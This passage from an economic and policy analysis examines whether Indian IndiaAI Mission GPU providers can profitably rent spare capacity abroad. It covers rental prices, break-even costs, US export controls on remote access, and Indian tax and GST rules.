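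The purchase also complicates the plan to sell abroad, because once the government has bought all the time on a chip, the provider has no hours left to offer foreign customers. Exports would then have to come from the roughly 45,000 GPUs of the earlier rounds or from chips outside the Mission. If the government instead let providers resell the hours that no Indian applicant wants, the contract would have to settle who keeps the foreign customer's money. If the provider kept it all, it would receive two payments for the same hour, one of them from Indian taxpayers. If the government took most of it, exports could cover a good part of the cost of idle time, but the provider would have little reason to look for buyers.

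The risk from ageing chips depends mainly on whether the price is fixed. The L1 price for a B200 fell by 10% between May 2025 and April 2026. If it continued to fall by 10% a year while the government kept paying ₹290.70, the government would spend about ₹2,300 crore more over five years than if it renegotiated annually. It would also own hours on chips that fewer people wanted, since an applicant in 2031 would presumably prefer Nvidia's latest chips to a subsidised B200.

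Prices can also rise, and E2E announced an increase in July 2026. Dua told investors that over a cycle of five or six years any set of chips would see good times and slightly bad ones, with demand short in some periods and supply short in others. When supply was short, a government paying a fixed price would get computing time for less than the market rate, and its users would have chips that commercial customers were queuing for. If the price could only move down, as under the quarterly bidding rule, the providers would still bear the risk that their chips lose value as they age. Their lenders would know how many hours the government had promised to buy but not how much those hours would earn.

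## Can the companies sell spare capacity abroad at a profit?

At the rental prices of autumn 2026, selling spare GPU time abroad should be profitable. On the world market, a B200 rented for more than twice its L1 price, and a provider whose Mission users took only a fifth of its hours could break even by selling roughly another fifth abroad. That could change quickly, because B200 rents have nearly doubled since April. Customers also pay much less per hour under long contracts. E2E Networks seems to be the only one of the 14 companies that has announced a signed contract to rent GPUs to a foreign customer.

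### What GPUs rent for elsewhere

GPU rental has no single world price. Large clouds charge several times as much as small ones for the same chip, and many customers negotiate unlisted discounts. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. The table compares its median on-demand prices for November 2026 with the latest L1 prices. It uses the 3 December closing rate of ₹92.97 to the dollar (Nagaland Post, *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar*, 2026). The rupee was slightly weaker in mid-2026, at ₹94.

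| Chip | L1 price (₹) | L1 price ($) | Median posted price ($) | Median posted price (₹) | L1 is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 153.00 | 1.65 | 3.92 | 364 | 58% |
| H200 | 140.00 | 1.51 | 4.61 | 429 | 67% |
| B200 | 290.70 | 3.13 | 7.99 | 743 | 61% |
| MI300X | 168.22 | 1.81 | 2.92 | 271 | 38% |

Posted prices exaggerate the gap, because customers often pay less. In mid-October, the week the officials' plan became public, customers were renting H100s from "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53, though the two figures come from different samples, so discounts may not explain the whole difference. But E2E and Yotta are neoclouds, so $2.74 (₹255) is probably the best guide to what they could charge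 abroad for an H100, and the L1 price is 40% below that.

The B200 seems to have no equivalent transaction price, only indices with different figures. In early December the data company Ornn put the price at $8.92 an hour and the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Even the lower figure may be more than an Indian provider could charge, because SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives extra weight to the largest clouds, whose prices are usually the highest.

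The Indian providers' own commercial rates are harder to establish. It is unclear whether any customer paid the official "market price" of ₹480 an hour for an H100 (about $5.16 today). E2E's contract with an American AI company is worth $7.7 million over six months. At $2.35 an hour, the going rate for a one-year H100 contract shortly before E2E signed, that would pay for about 750 chips running continuously. If the contract covers many more H100s, E2E charged less than the going rate.

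### Are L1 prices really far below everyone else's?

L1 prices are far below typical prices elsewhere but not below the cheapest ones, although an official told Business Standard that they were far below those anywhere else. An H100 cost as little as $1.49 (₹139) on the marketplace Vast.ai in October, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists an H200 at $1.00 (₹93), a B200 at $3.06 (₹284) and an MI300X at $1.11 (₹103). All four prices are below L1, and the MI300X price is about what an Indian user would pay after the full subsidy.

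Such listings offer a somewhat different product. On a marketplace, the machine may belong to a small firm with spare hardware and no support staff. Some of the lowest prices are for "spot" rental, where the provider can take the chip back at short notice. Sarı finds that spot prices for recent chips are typically about 46% below on-demand prices at the same provider. A few listings are hard to believe, such as GPUTable's lowest price for an H100 SXM of $0.158 an hour, which would barely pay for the electricity.

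Established clouds charge far more for a dedicated machine. IntuitionLabs lists an H100 at $5.97 an hour on AWS, reserved and paid for in advance, and $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. The L1 price of $1.65 is far below both.

The official's claim would have been much weaker a year earlier. SemiAnalysis's price history shows that in October 2025 the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour. The Mission's first L1 price for a one-year rental was ₹130, which is $1.40 at the December 2026 exchange rate and was a little more at the time, when the rupee was stronger. That was a good price, but not far below the market.

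B200 prices changed even faster. In about April 2026, when the L1 price fell to ₹290.70, it was only about 16% below SemiAnalysis's index, which stood at $3.68. The index rose to $5.52 by September and $6.62 by December, when ₹290.70 was less than half the index price. If these figures all come from the same series, most of the gap between Indian and foreign B200 prices opened after the last known bids.

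### Will the high prices last?

GPU rental prices began to rise because of a shortage. By early 2026, on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out, and customers who had some would not give them up, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. AI companies that had just raised large sums were buying whatever they could find. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour, even though the chip was by then about two generations old.

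In late November, however, signs of excess supply appeared. The summary of The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who described AI start-ups quietly trying to pass on rented servers they did not need. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX, which rents out AI data centres, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

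The price indices had barely reacted by early December. According to Сизов, Ornn saw one small dip in on-demand prices when new American limits on remote access took effect, and the data company Silicon Data saw no effect on demand. The brokers may be seeing a surplus before it affects the indices, since a company looks for a buyer before it accepts a lower price. But the reports of unsold servers may instead describe a few companies that ordered too much, while Ornn's and Silicon Data's figures cover a whole market.

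The chief executive of the cloud company General Compute told TechCrunch that about one gigawatt of computing capacity might return to the market as providers dropped Chinese customers, but did not expect an extreme glut. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, one gigawatt would power 500,000 GPUs, more than ten times the Mission's whole pool. Indian providers would be looking for their first foreign customers while much larger sellers were looking for new ones.

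Another risk is that customers may run out of money. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI output fell, as OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other and cheap open models improved. A company that rents GPUs to run a chatbot therefore pays more for its main input and earns less for what it sells. This gives it a strong reason to try a cheaper provider in India, but it may go out of business before it can renew its contract.

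CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same debate, adds that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. Some of the market's apparent strength may depend on that support.

### What it costs to run a GPU in India

Because most of a provider's costs are fixed, the cost of each hour sold depends mainly on how many hours it sells:

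Cost per sold hour = (yearly capital cost + yearly running cost) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours sold)

If a chip costs a provider ₹8.76 lakh a year, each hour sold costs ₹100 when the provider sells all 8,760 hours in the year and ₹200 when it sells half of them.

The example below is for one B200 and assumes that the chip costs $50,000 (₹46.5 lakh). CFi.CN reports that a cloud company can recover its investment in the chip in about nine months at current rents. Nine months is 6,570 hours, which at $6.62–8.92 an hour implies a cost of roughly $43,000–59,000. The example adds $12,500 for the chip's share of the building. Yotta gave Business Standard an estimate of $750 million for a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi, or $6,250 a kilowatt, and a B200 might need two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

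The other inputs are round assumptions: 10% interest, electricity at ₹9 a kilowatt-hour, and staff, repairs and software at 5% of the chip's cost each year. The chip lasts five years, slightly less than the cycle E2E's managing director described to investors, and then has no resale value. The building lasts 15 years.

| Cost of one B200 | ₹ lakh a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server, repaid over five years | 12.26 | 69% |
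| Building, repaid over 15 years | 1.53 | 9% |
| Electricity | 1.58 | 9% |
| Staff, repairs and software | 2.32 | 13% |
| Total | 17.69 | 100% |

This works out at ₹202 ($2.17) an hour if the provider sells every hour of the year.

India has an advantage only on the smaller costs, since Nvidia's chips cost roughly the same in every country. Rhodium Group ranks Mumbai as the second-cheapest major data-centre hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai, but even if the building were free, the cost would fall by only ₹17 an hour.

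Many companies get no advantage from India's electricity prices. India generates power cheaply, and average wholesale prices fell by 16% in 2025, but industrial customers pay high duties and transmission charges, as well as surcharges that subsidise other users. Generation is cheap mainly because of solar power, which is available only by day, and the grid was too weak to carry 11% of it in the second quarter of 2026. Data centres also need power at night, which Rhodium Group expects will require additional and probably more expensive sources.

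Borrowing costs matter at least as much as electricity costs. Raising the interest rate from 10% to 14% would add about ₹19 an hour, slightly more than doubling the price of electricity would. A small provider borrowing at a high rate could easily lose all its savings from cheap land. This is one reason the promised five-year purchase might help companies compete abroad, even though it would give them no GPU hours to export.

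### How many hours must a provider sell?

The break-even point is the full-use cost divided by the price. At the L1 price, a provider has to sell 69% of the B200's hours to break even (202 ÷ 290.70). The next table shows the same calculation for world prices, and for a company that wants to recover the chip's cost in three years, which raises the full-use cost to ₹275.

| Price of a B200 | ₹ an hour | Break-even over five years | Break-even over three years |
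|---|---|---|---|
| L1 price | 291 | 69% | 95% |
| SemiAnalysis index, about April 2026 ($3.68) | 342 | 59% | 80% |
| SemiAnalysis index, December 2026 ($6.62) | 615 | 33% | 45% |
| Median posted price, November 2026 ($7.99) | 743 | 27% | 37% |

The three-year column helps explain why executives doubted that the April price was sustainable. To recover their money in the usual three years at the L1 price, companies would have to sell almost every GPU hour, far more than the Mission's users were taking in early 2026.

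At December's world rental price, a provider could leave the chip idle for two-thirds of the year and still break even over five years. At April's price it could not, and exporting would be only slightly better than having the Mission book the chip full-time. The case for exporting therefore depends heavily on whether rents stay near their December level.

The table also assumes the price stays constant for five years. If the L1 price fell by 10% a year, it would average about ₹238 over the chip's life, and the break-even share would rise to 85%. The chip's cost is also uncertain. The break-even share at L1 would be about 62% if the chip cost $43,000 and close to 80% if it cost $59,000.

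### What exports would add

Once a company has bought a chip, it gains from selling an idle hour at any price above the extra cost of serving the customer. In this example, the extra electricity for a B200 costs at most ₹18 an hour. Even the lowest marketplace price of ₹284 would leave more than ₹260 towards the loan, before deducting the marketplace's fee and the cost of support.

The next table shows what one B200 would earn or lose in a year. The lower export price is half of SemiAnalysis's December figure, to allow for a discount to attract customers or a fall in market prices.

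| Hours sold to Mission users at L1 | Hours exported | Export price (₹) | Yearly profit or loss (₹ lakh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | none | – | −12.1 |
| 22% | 30% | 308 | −4.0 |
| 22% | 50% | 308 | +1.4 |
| 22% | 30% | 615 | +4.1 |
| 80% | none | – | +2.7 |

With no exports, a provider at the Mission's early-2026 level of use would lose ₹12 lakh a year on each chip. Exports improve the result in every case. The provider could break even by exporting just over 22% of the hours at ₹615 an hour, or about 45% at ₹308.

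Providers could also earn useful sums from the H100s they already own. If foreign customers rented 10,000 of them for half the year at $2.74 an hour each, the providers would receive about $120 million, or ₹1,116 crore. That is nearly three times what the whole Mission had received from the government by February 2026. Earning dollars would also protect providers from a falling rupee when they buy more chips.

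### Long contracts pay less

A provider can't estimate its annual revenue by multiplying the hourly on-demand price by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, because customers who rent by the hour may leave at any time and those who commit for longer expect a lower price. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what AI data centres earn from contracts of different lengths. The American cloud company CoreWeave disclosed about $40 million a year per megawatt on deals of three to six months. Recent three-year contracts at IREN, another cloud company, brought in a little over $20 million, and five-year contracts at several companies brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

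Assuming 500 chips per megawatt, the hourly price per chip is about ₹850 for the short deals, ₹425 for three years and ₹206–397 for five. These estimates are very rough because the contracts cover different chips and define a megawatt in different ways. The B200's L1 price of ₹291 is near the middle of the five-year range.

This makes the L1 price look less unfavourable to providers. It is very low for a customer who can leave at any time, but reasonable for one who commits to paying for every hour for five years. The Mission's ordinary users pay close to the long-contract price without making that commitment, and the provider bears the risk of unsold hours.

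Short export deals pay well now, but the provider has to find new customers every few months in a market that may be weakening. A five-year foreign contract would remove most of that risk, but at the bottom of the price range it would barely cover the ₹202 cost. It would also commit the chips for five years, so the provider could no longer describe them as spare capacity that Indian users could claim when needed.

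### Who would rent GPUs in India?

Some computing work is easy to send abroad. To train a model, a customer uploads the data once, leaves the chips running for days or weeks and downloads the result. Sending 100 terabytes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours, a minor delay for a month-long job. Batch work, such as translating a million documents overnight, is even easier to send because nobody is waiting for each answer.

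Distance matters more when someone is waiting for the answer. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Mumbai is around 7,200 kilometres from London and 12,500 from New York, so a round trip takes at least 72 milliseconds to London and 125 to New York, and longer in practice because cables don't run straight. Someone chatting with an AI model would hardly notice that delay if the answer took several seconds to write. A voice assistant, or a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, would feel slower. Customers in the Gulf and South-East Asia are closer, so their delays would be shorter.

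The largest AI companies pay high prices for computing they can give up at short notice. SpaceX rents data centres to Google and to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, on deals with a 90-day notice period after an initial term. Cape Fear Advisors cite an estimate by the bank HSBC that these deals cost $22–50 million a year per megawatt, more than any of the five-year contracts. The deals are good evidence of demand for GPUs on flexible terms, but weaker evidence of demand for the Mission's GPUs, because a company of that size usually wants tens of thousands of new chips in one place. By 30 November, according to Parekh, Anthropic was also returning some rented chips.

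Few of the Mission's providers could supply a large training run. Among those that own their chips, only Yotta lists more than 2,500 of any one modern training chip, and a fast network may not link them all. Companies with 500 H200s can still serve customers who adapt existing models, train small ones or need chips for research. E2E's American customer, which trains large models, may be among the largest that providers other than Yotta can attract.

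Older chips are less of a handicap than their age suggests. SemiAnalysis found that the price of H100s rose during the shortage, and EconoTimes found that it was still 4.6% higher in mid-October than a month earlier. In Sarı's index, the median price for chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include the H100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 over the same period. H100s seem to be holding their value for now, but the drop in the older group's prices suggests that providers should sell their idle hours soon.

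The MI300X would be harder to rent out abroad at a profit, because its rent is the lowest of the four chips and fewer developers know how to use AMD's software. None of the MI300X listings in Sarı's November catalogue had confirmed stock. Strong demand could explain this, but 84% of the listings had no stock information.

Foreign customers will also want to know how often the machines fail. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm told Akshita Singh that service-level agreements, in which a provider promises a certain level of reliability, mattered as much as buying hardware. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis told her that power availability and grid reliability could limit Indian data centres as much as a shortage of GPUs. An Indian researcher paying ₹92 an hour may put up with an outage, but an American company paying ₹255 can rent from someone else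 and would probably want the contract to include refunds for outages.

Rhodium Group names Chinese AI developers as one group of buyers who might accept all this. They are short of chips and would be keen to rent India's excess capacity if American rules allowed it. The new limits on remote access have probably closed much of that market, so Indian providers would have to find most of their customers in other countries.

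### What the providers have sold and what they plan

The companies have far more plans to sell capacity abroad than signed contracts. The table covers only GPU time sold to customers outside India and leaves out ordinary data-centre space.

| Company | Signed foreign contract | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| E2E Networks | Six months, $7.7 million, with an American AI company | International sales through a Delaware subsidiary |
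| Yotta | None found | Proposed 17,000 B300s for the Mission and global clients; about 95,000 more Nvidia chips |
| Sify | None found | None found |
| Tata Communications | None found | None found |
| Netmagic (NTT) | None found | None found |
| Jio Platforms | None found | None found |

For the last four companies, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they have not sold capacity abroad. They are parts of large groups or sell many other services, so they are unlikely to issue a press release for a contract worth a few million dollars. Tata Communications and NTT already sell network services to multinationals, so they have foreign customers to approach. But the Mission's table lists only about 1,000 GPUs each for Tata Communications, Netmagic and Jio, which leaves them little to offer foreign customers from that pool.

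E2E has an American contract, but it is worth only just over a quarter of the ₹265 crore that E2E is due from the Mission's orders for Gnani and GAN. E2E's much larger Blackwell contract appears to be the one that Business Standard's *E2E Network inks Rs 1,000-cr AI infrastructure deal* (2026) reported in August. It is unclear whether that customer is foreign, so the contract isn't yet evidence of exports.

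Sify has had more success selling space than most providers have had renting out GPUs. It had sold 129 megawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of March 2026 and had contracts to deliver another 81 over the following year, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s data-centre boom needs a clearer capacity count* (2026). In June 2025, customers had taken about 86% of Sify's installed capacity. A data-centre tenant pays for power and space and usually brings its own servers, so Sify earns rent even if the tenant's chips are idle.

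Renting data centre space to foreign cloud companies may be the more natural export for companies with good buildings and few GPUs, because it requires neither spare chips nor the government's encouragement. It would not put the Mission's idle GPUs to use, though.

Yotta has by far the most capacity to sell. NVIDIA says that Yotta's Shakti Cloud runs on more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the B300, and that it is designed for Indian companies and public bodies. These chips probably include some or all of the 17,000 B300s that Yotta proposed for round four.

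Yotta's next purchase is much bigger and less certain. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told Business Standard that the company was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s. He expected them to arrive between March and June 2027 and start operating between May and August. By contrast, the newspaper said that AMI Intelligence, a Hyderabad company outside the Mission, had placed a binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubins.

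The planned 120-megawatt building in Delhi would provide 2.4 kilowatts for each Vera Rubin, but only 1.3 kilowatts per chip if all 95,000 chips went there. Because 1.3 kilowatts is probably too little once servers and cooling are included, Yotta would need more space or have to put some of the chips elsewhere.

Gupta put the cost of the Vera Rubins at $7.5 billion, including networking. They make up just over half of the planned chips, yet would cost almost seven times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. The Mission could not buy enough computing time to pay for them, and evidence of weak demand in India makes it unlikely that other Indian customers could make up the difference soon. Yotta must be counting on a very large increase in Indian demand, foreign customers, or both.

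Under the earlier example's assumptions, a $150,000 chip would cost about ₹542, or $5.83, an hour at full use. If Yotta sold 70% of the hours, it would need to charge about $8.33 an hour to cover its costs. In early November, the median posted price of the B300, the most similar chip in Sarı's index, was $9.32 an hour on demand but only $5.02 for customers who reserved in advance. Business Standard reports that a Vera Rubin runs models five times as fast as a Blackwell chip, so it should earn considerably more than a B300. But Yotta would be offering its chips in mid-2027, about a year after Microsoft, Google and Oracle started receiving theirs.

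## What do export controls and tax law allow?

Indian law lets the Mission's providers rent GPUs to customers almost anywhere, but the chips contain American technology, so American export rules apply too. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre in any country has needed an American licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing than about 750 H100s provide. Foreign customers pay no Indian goods and services tax, but an Indian provider pays ordinary income tax on what it earns from them. The tax holiday in India's 2026 budget is for foreign cloud companies.

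### Shipping chips to India

American export controls apply to a chip wherever it goes. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, also applies them to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. An Nvidia GPU shipped from Taiwan to Mumbai is therefore subject to the rules even if it never enters the United States. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote the rules in November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

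Exporters don't need a licence to send advanced GPUs to an ordinary commercial buyer in India, because India is in none of the three country groups that require one (D:1, D:4 and D:5). The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. An Indian company can now import B200s more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

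India nearly faced much stricter rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains. India was not among the close allies with easy access, and most countries in its position would have had a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s until the end of 2027. Yotta's planned purchases alone would have exceeded that limit. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and withdrew it on 19 November 2026. No worldwide licensing system has replaced it.

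The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is in India. The requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

No agreement between India and the United States appears to exempt India from these controls or guarantee it a set number of chips. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods and cooperate on export controls. Later that month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. These are political commitments, and BIS could still add India to its list of countries to which chip exports need a licence.

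### When renting out a chip needs a licence

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a guide from the law firm Wiley.

The November rule closes much of this gap by restricting how data centres use the chips. A seller needs a licence to ship the chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China. If the data centre takes on those customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence, so the American rule can apply to an Indian company renting out hardware it already owns in India.

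The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or any D:5 country, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

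1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The next table uses the manufacturers' published speeds to work out how many chips fit under the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| L40S | 5,864 | 2,046 |
| H100 SXM or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| MI300X | about 20,900 | 573 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 200–222 |

So a provider in India may rent controlled chips to a company based in China or to its subsidiary, provided the total stays under the limit and no other restriction applies. A military project of any size, for example, could need a licence. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was training an AI model for weapons or military intelligence.

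The limit is generous for a small provider but tight for Yotta. Jio could rent Chinese customers all 752 H200s in the Mission's table and stay just below the limit, as long as it gave them none of its other chips. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting out 757 H100s would bring in about $18 million a year. Yotta's 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s come to about 425 million TPP, so it could offer Chinese customers less than 3% of that capacity if BIS counted all of it together.

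BIS adds up the computing in data centres that are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as a single system. A provider with sites in Mumbai and Delhi therefore may not be able to rent Chinese customers 757 H100s at each. TPP measures speed, however long the chips are used, so 2,000 H100s rented for a weekend would apparently break the limit even though 700 rented for a year would not.

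BIS will decide each application above the limit on its merits. It exempts recommendation systems such as those that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. None of the Mission's providers has announced a Chinese customer, so the deadline may not affect them.

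### Checking customers

BIS requires "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. To stay within the rule, a provider therefore has to trace each customer's owners up to the ultimate parent and find out where that parent has its headquarters, even if the customer has a registered address in Dubai or London. The provider also has to keep a running total of the computing it supplies to all customers under Chinese ownership or control.

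A provider can't protect itself by not asking about its customers. American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a legal guide to the May guidance, recommends tracing a buyer's ultimate beneficial owners. That advice is for chip exporters, but the same check would now suit a company that rents out computing time.

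BIS had already applied similar conditions to chips sold directly to China. In a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, it required the Chinese buyer to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties could not use the chips remotely. A provider in India doesn't need to meet that condition, but it is a reasonable guide to the controls BIS would expect in a licence application.

Indian law already requires much of the same information. Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, India's cyber-security agency, require data centres and cloud companies to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership pattern and reason for hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. The Indian rules don't require a provider to calculate how much computing its Chinese-owned customers are using in total.

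Selling through an online marketplace is the easiest way to find foreign customers quickly, but it makes these checks harder because the marketplace may not tell the provider who is using the machines. The American rule covers indirect access, so a provider would need the marketplace to screen customers or block the restricted ones.

Many providers may avoid Chinese customers altogether. Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers of Nvidia chips were warning GPU cloud companies against renting to Chinese customers, according to the summary of Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). A provider that needs more chips from those sellers has a good reason to refuse Chinese customers even when the law allows it to serve them.

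### Three possible customers

Suppose a start-up in Berlin wants to rent 64 H100s for three months to train a medical model. Its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Germany, so the limit does not apply and the provider needs no American licence. A Chinese venture fund with a 10% stake would not normally change this, although the provider should check that the fund doesn't control the company by other means. The start-up would face more requirements under European privacy law if its training data included patients' records.

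A Chinese AI developer's subsidiary in Singapore has its ultimate parent in China, so BIS treats it much like the parent. Renting it 500 H100s would use 7.9 million of the 12 million TPP allowed without a licence, so the provider could accept the order if it had no other such customers. If the provider was already renting 300 H100s to another Chinese-owned company in the same data centre, the total would reach 12.7 million, and it would probably need a licence. Singapore's place on the new list of countries makes no difference, because the chips stay in India. A locally owned Singaporean company could rent 5,000 H100s without a licence.

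The subsidiary would find it much harder to buy the chips and pay the Indian company to house them. It would need a licence for even one advanced GPU, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials start from a presumption of refusing sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. American policy is therefore considerably more lenient towards renting than buying, even after the November rule.

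Whether a provider may serve a sanctioned customer depends on who imposed the sanctions. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a licence. The November rule narrows BIS's older view of cloud computing but does not abandon it, so a small rental to a listed company may still not count as supplying goods. Few providers would want to test that, since BIS could add them to the list and cut off their supply of chips.

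The US Treasury has a separate list of people and companies whose assets it has frozen, and Americans generally may not do business with them. The Treasury can also penalise a foreign company, such as an Indian provider, that causes an American bank to break these sanctions, and payments in dollars usually pass through an American bank. E2E's new Delaware subsidiary is an American company, so it has to follow the sanctions directly. So do Amazon and Google, whose capacity six of the Mission's providers resell.

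India enforces United Nations sanctions but has no general duty to enforce American ones. A Russian company under only American sanctions might therefore be a lawful customer in India, especially if it paid in rupees. The provider would still risk American penalties, and the 12 million TPP limit would apply because Russia is in D:5.

A customer's ownership may also matter. In 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended the extension for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS renewed it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and it is unclear whether BIS did. If it did not, a provider has to check whether the customer is listed and whether any listed organisation owns a large part of it.

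### The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies

On 1 February 2026 Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services around the world. Without it, a foreign company that ran its service from India might have created a taxable presence there, and India could then have claimed tax on a share of its profits. The holiday removes that risk for companies that meet the conditions.

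The Finance Bill limited the exemption to foreign companies that the government approves by name. They must buy data-centre services from an approved centre that an Indian company owns and operates, and they must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax in the normal way. If an American cloud company served a Brazilian bank from Mumbai, its income from the bank would be exempt. If it served a hospital in Pune, the hospital would buy from the reseller, and India would tax the reseller's profit.

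An Indian-owned provider doesn't qualify, because India taxes its own companies on their worldwide income, most of them at about 25%. An older tax break for exporters in special economic zones is closed to new units, so it wouldn't help a company starting to export now. If a B200 serving both Mission users and foreign customers earned the ₹4.1 lakh a year in the earlier example, income tax would take roughly ₹1 lakh of it.

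The tax holiday may put Indian providers at a disadvantage. A foreign cloud company could rent space in the same building, buy the same chips and pay no Indian tax on the same foreign sale. It would normally still pay tax at home, so its advantage depends on its home country's rate. The American federal rate is 21%, only about four percentage points below India's.

Indian companies can gain indirectly by selling data-centre services to the foreign companies that qualify. Sify, which already rents out most of its space, is better placed to do this than a company that mainly sells GPU time. The Indian data-centre operator still pays tax on its profit. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign cloud company, the budget lets it declare a profit of 15% on its costs, which the tax authorities will accept without disputing the price it charges.

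A provider could try to use the tax holiday through a foreign subsidiary. E2E in India might sell GPU time to its Delaware company at cost plus 15%, and the Delaware company might resell it at the world price. If a B200 cost ₹202 an hour to run and rented for ₹615, the Indian parent would charge about ₹232, leaving ₹383 in the United States before expenses. This would work only if the government approved the subsidiary, the data centre qualified and GPU time counted as a data-centre service. Tax officials could also object that people in India were running the American company. The saving would be modest because the subsidiary would owe American tax. E2E has not said it plans to do this.

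### Goods and services tax on exports

India charges 18% goods and services tax (GST) on cloud services, but exports are zero-rated, so a foreign customer pays no GST and the provider can recover the tax it paid on its own purchases. An H100 priced at ₹255 an hour before tax costs a foreign customer ₹255 and an Indian customer just under ₹301, although an Indian business can usually reclaim the tax.

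A service counts as an export only if the supplier is in India, the customer is abroad, and the law treats the place of supply as outside India. The customer generally has to pay in foreign currency, though the central bank allows rupees in some cases. The supplier and customer can't be branches of the same company, but a separately incorporated subsidiary, such as E2E's in Delaware, counts as a different company.

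There was some doubt about the place of supply because the servers are in India. In September 2024 the tax authorities issued a circular on Indian data centres that host foreign cloud companies' data. They decided that the service is supplied where the customer is, so it counts as an export. The circular doesn't discuss renting GPU time to an AI developer, but the same reasoning should apply, and the ordinary rule for online services leads to the same answer.

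A provider that imports a $50,000 B200 pays 18% tax on it, or about ₹8.4 lakh. If it sells computing capacity abroad without charging GST, it can claim refunds of the tax on expenses such as software and rentals of electricity equipment, but the refund formula excludes capital goods such as GPUs. It can use the credit for the chip only against GST it owes on other sales, so a provider with few Indian customers could take a long time to recover the tax.

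Alternatively, the provider can use the credit from the chip to pay GST on its exports, then claim the payment back in cash. It would need exports worth ₹46.5 lakh to recover the full ₹8.4 lakh this way. At ₹615 an hour, that is about 7,560 hours, or more than ten months of continuous use. The provider has to finance the tax in the meantime, which adds to its borrowing costs.

### Foreign customers' data

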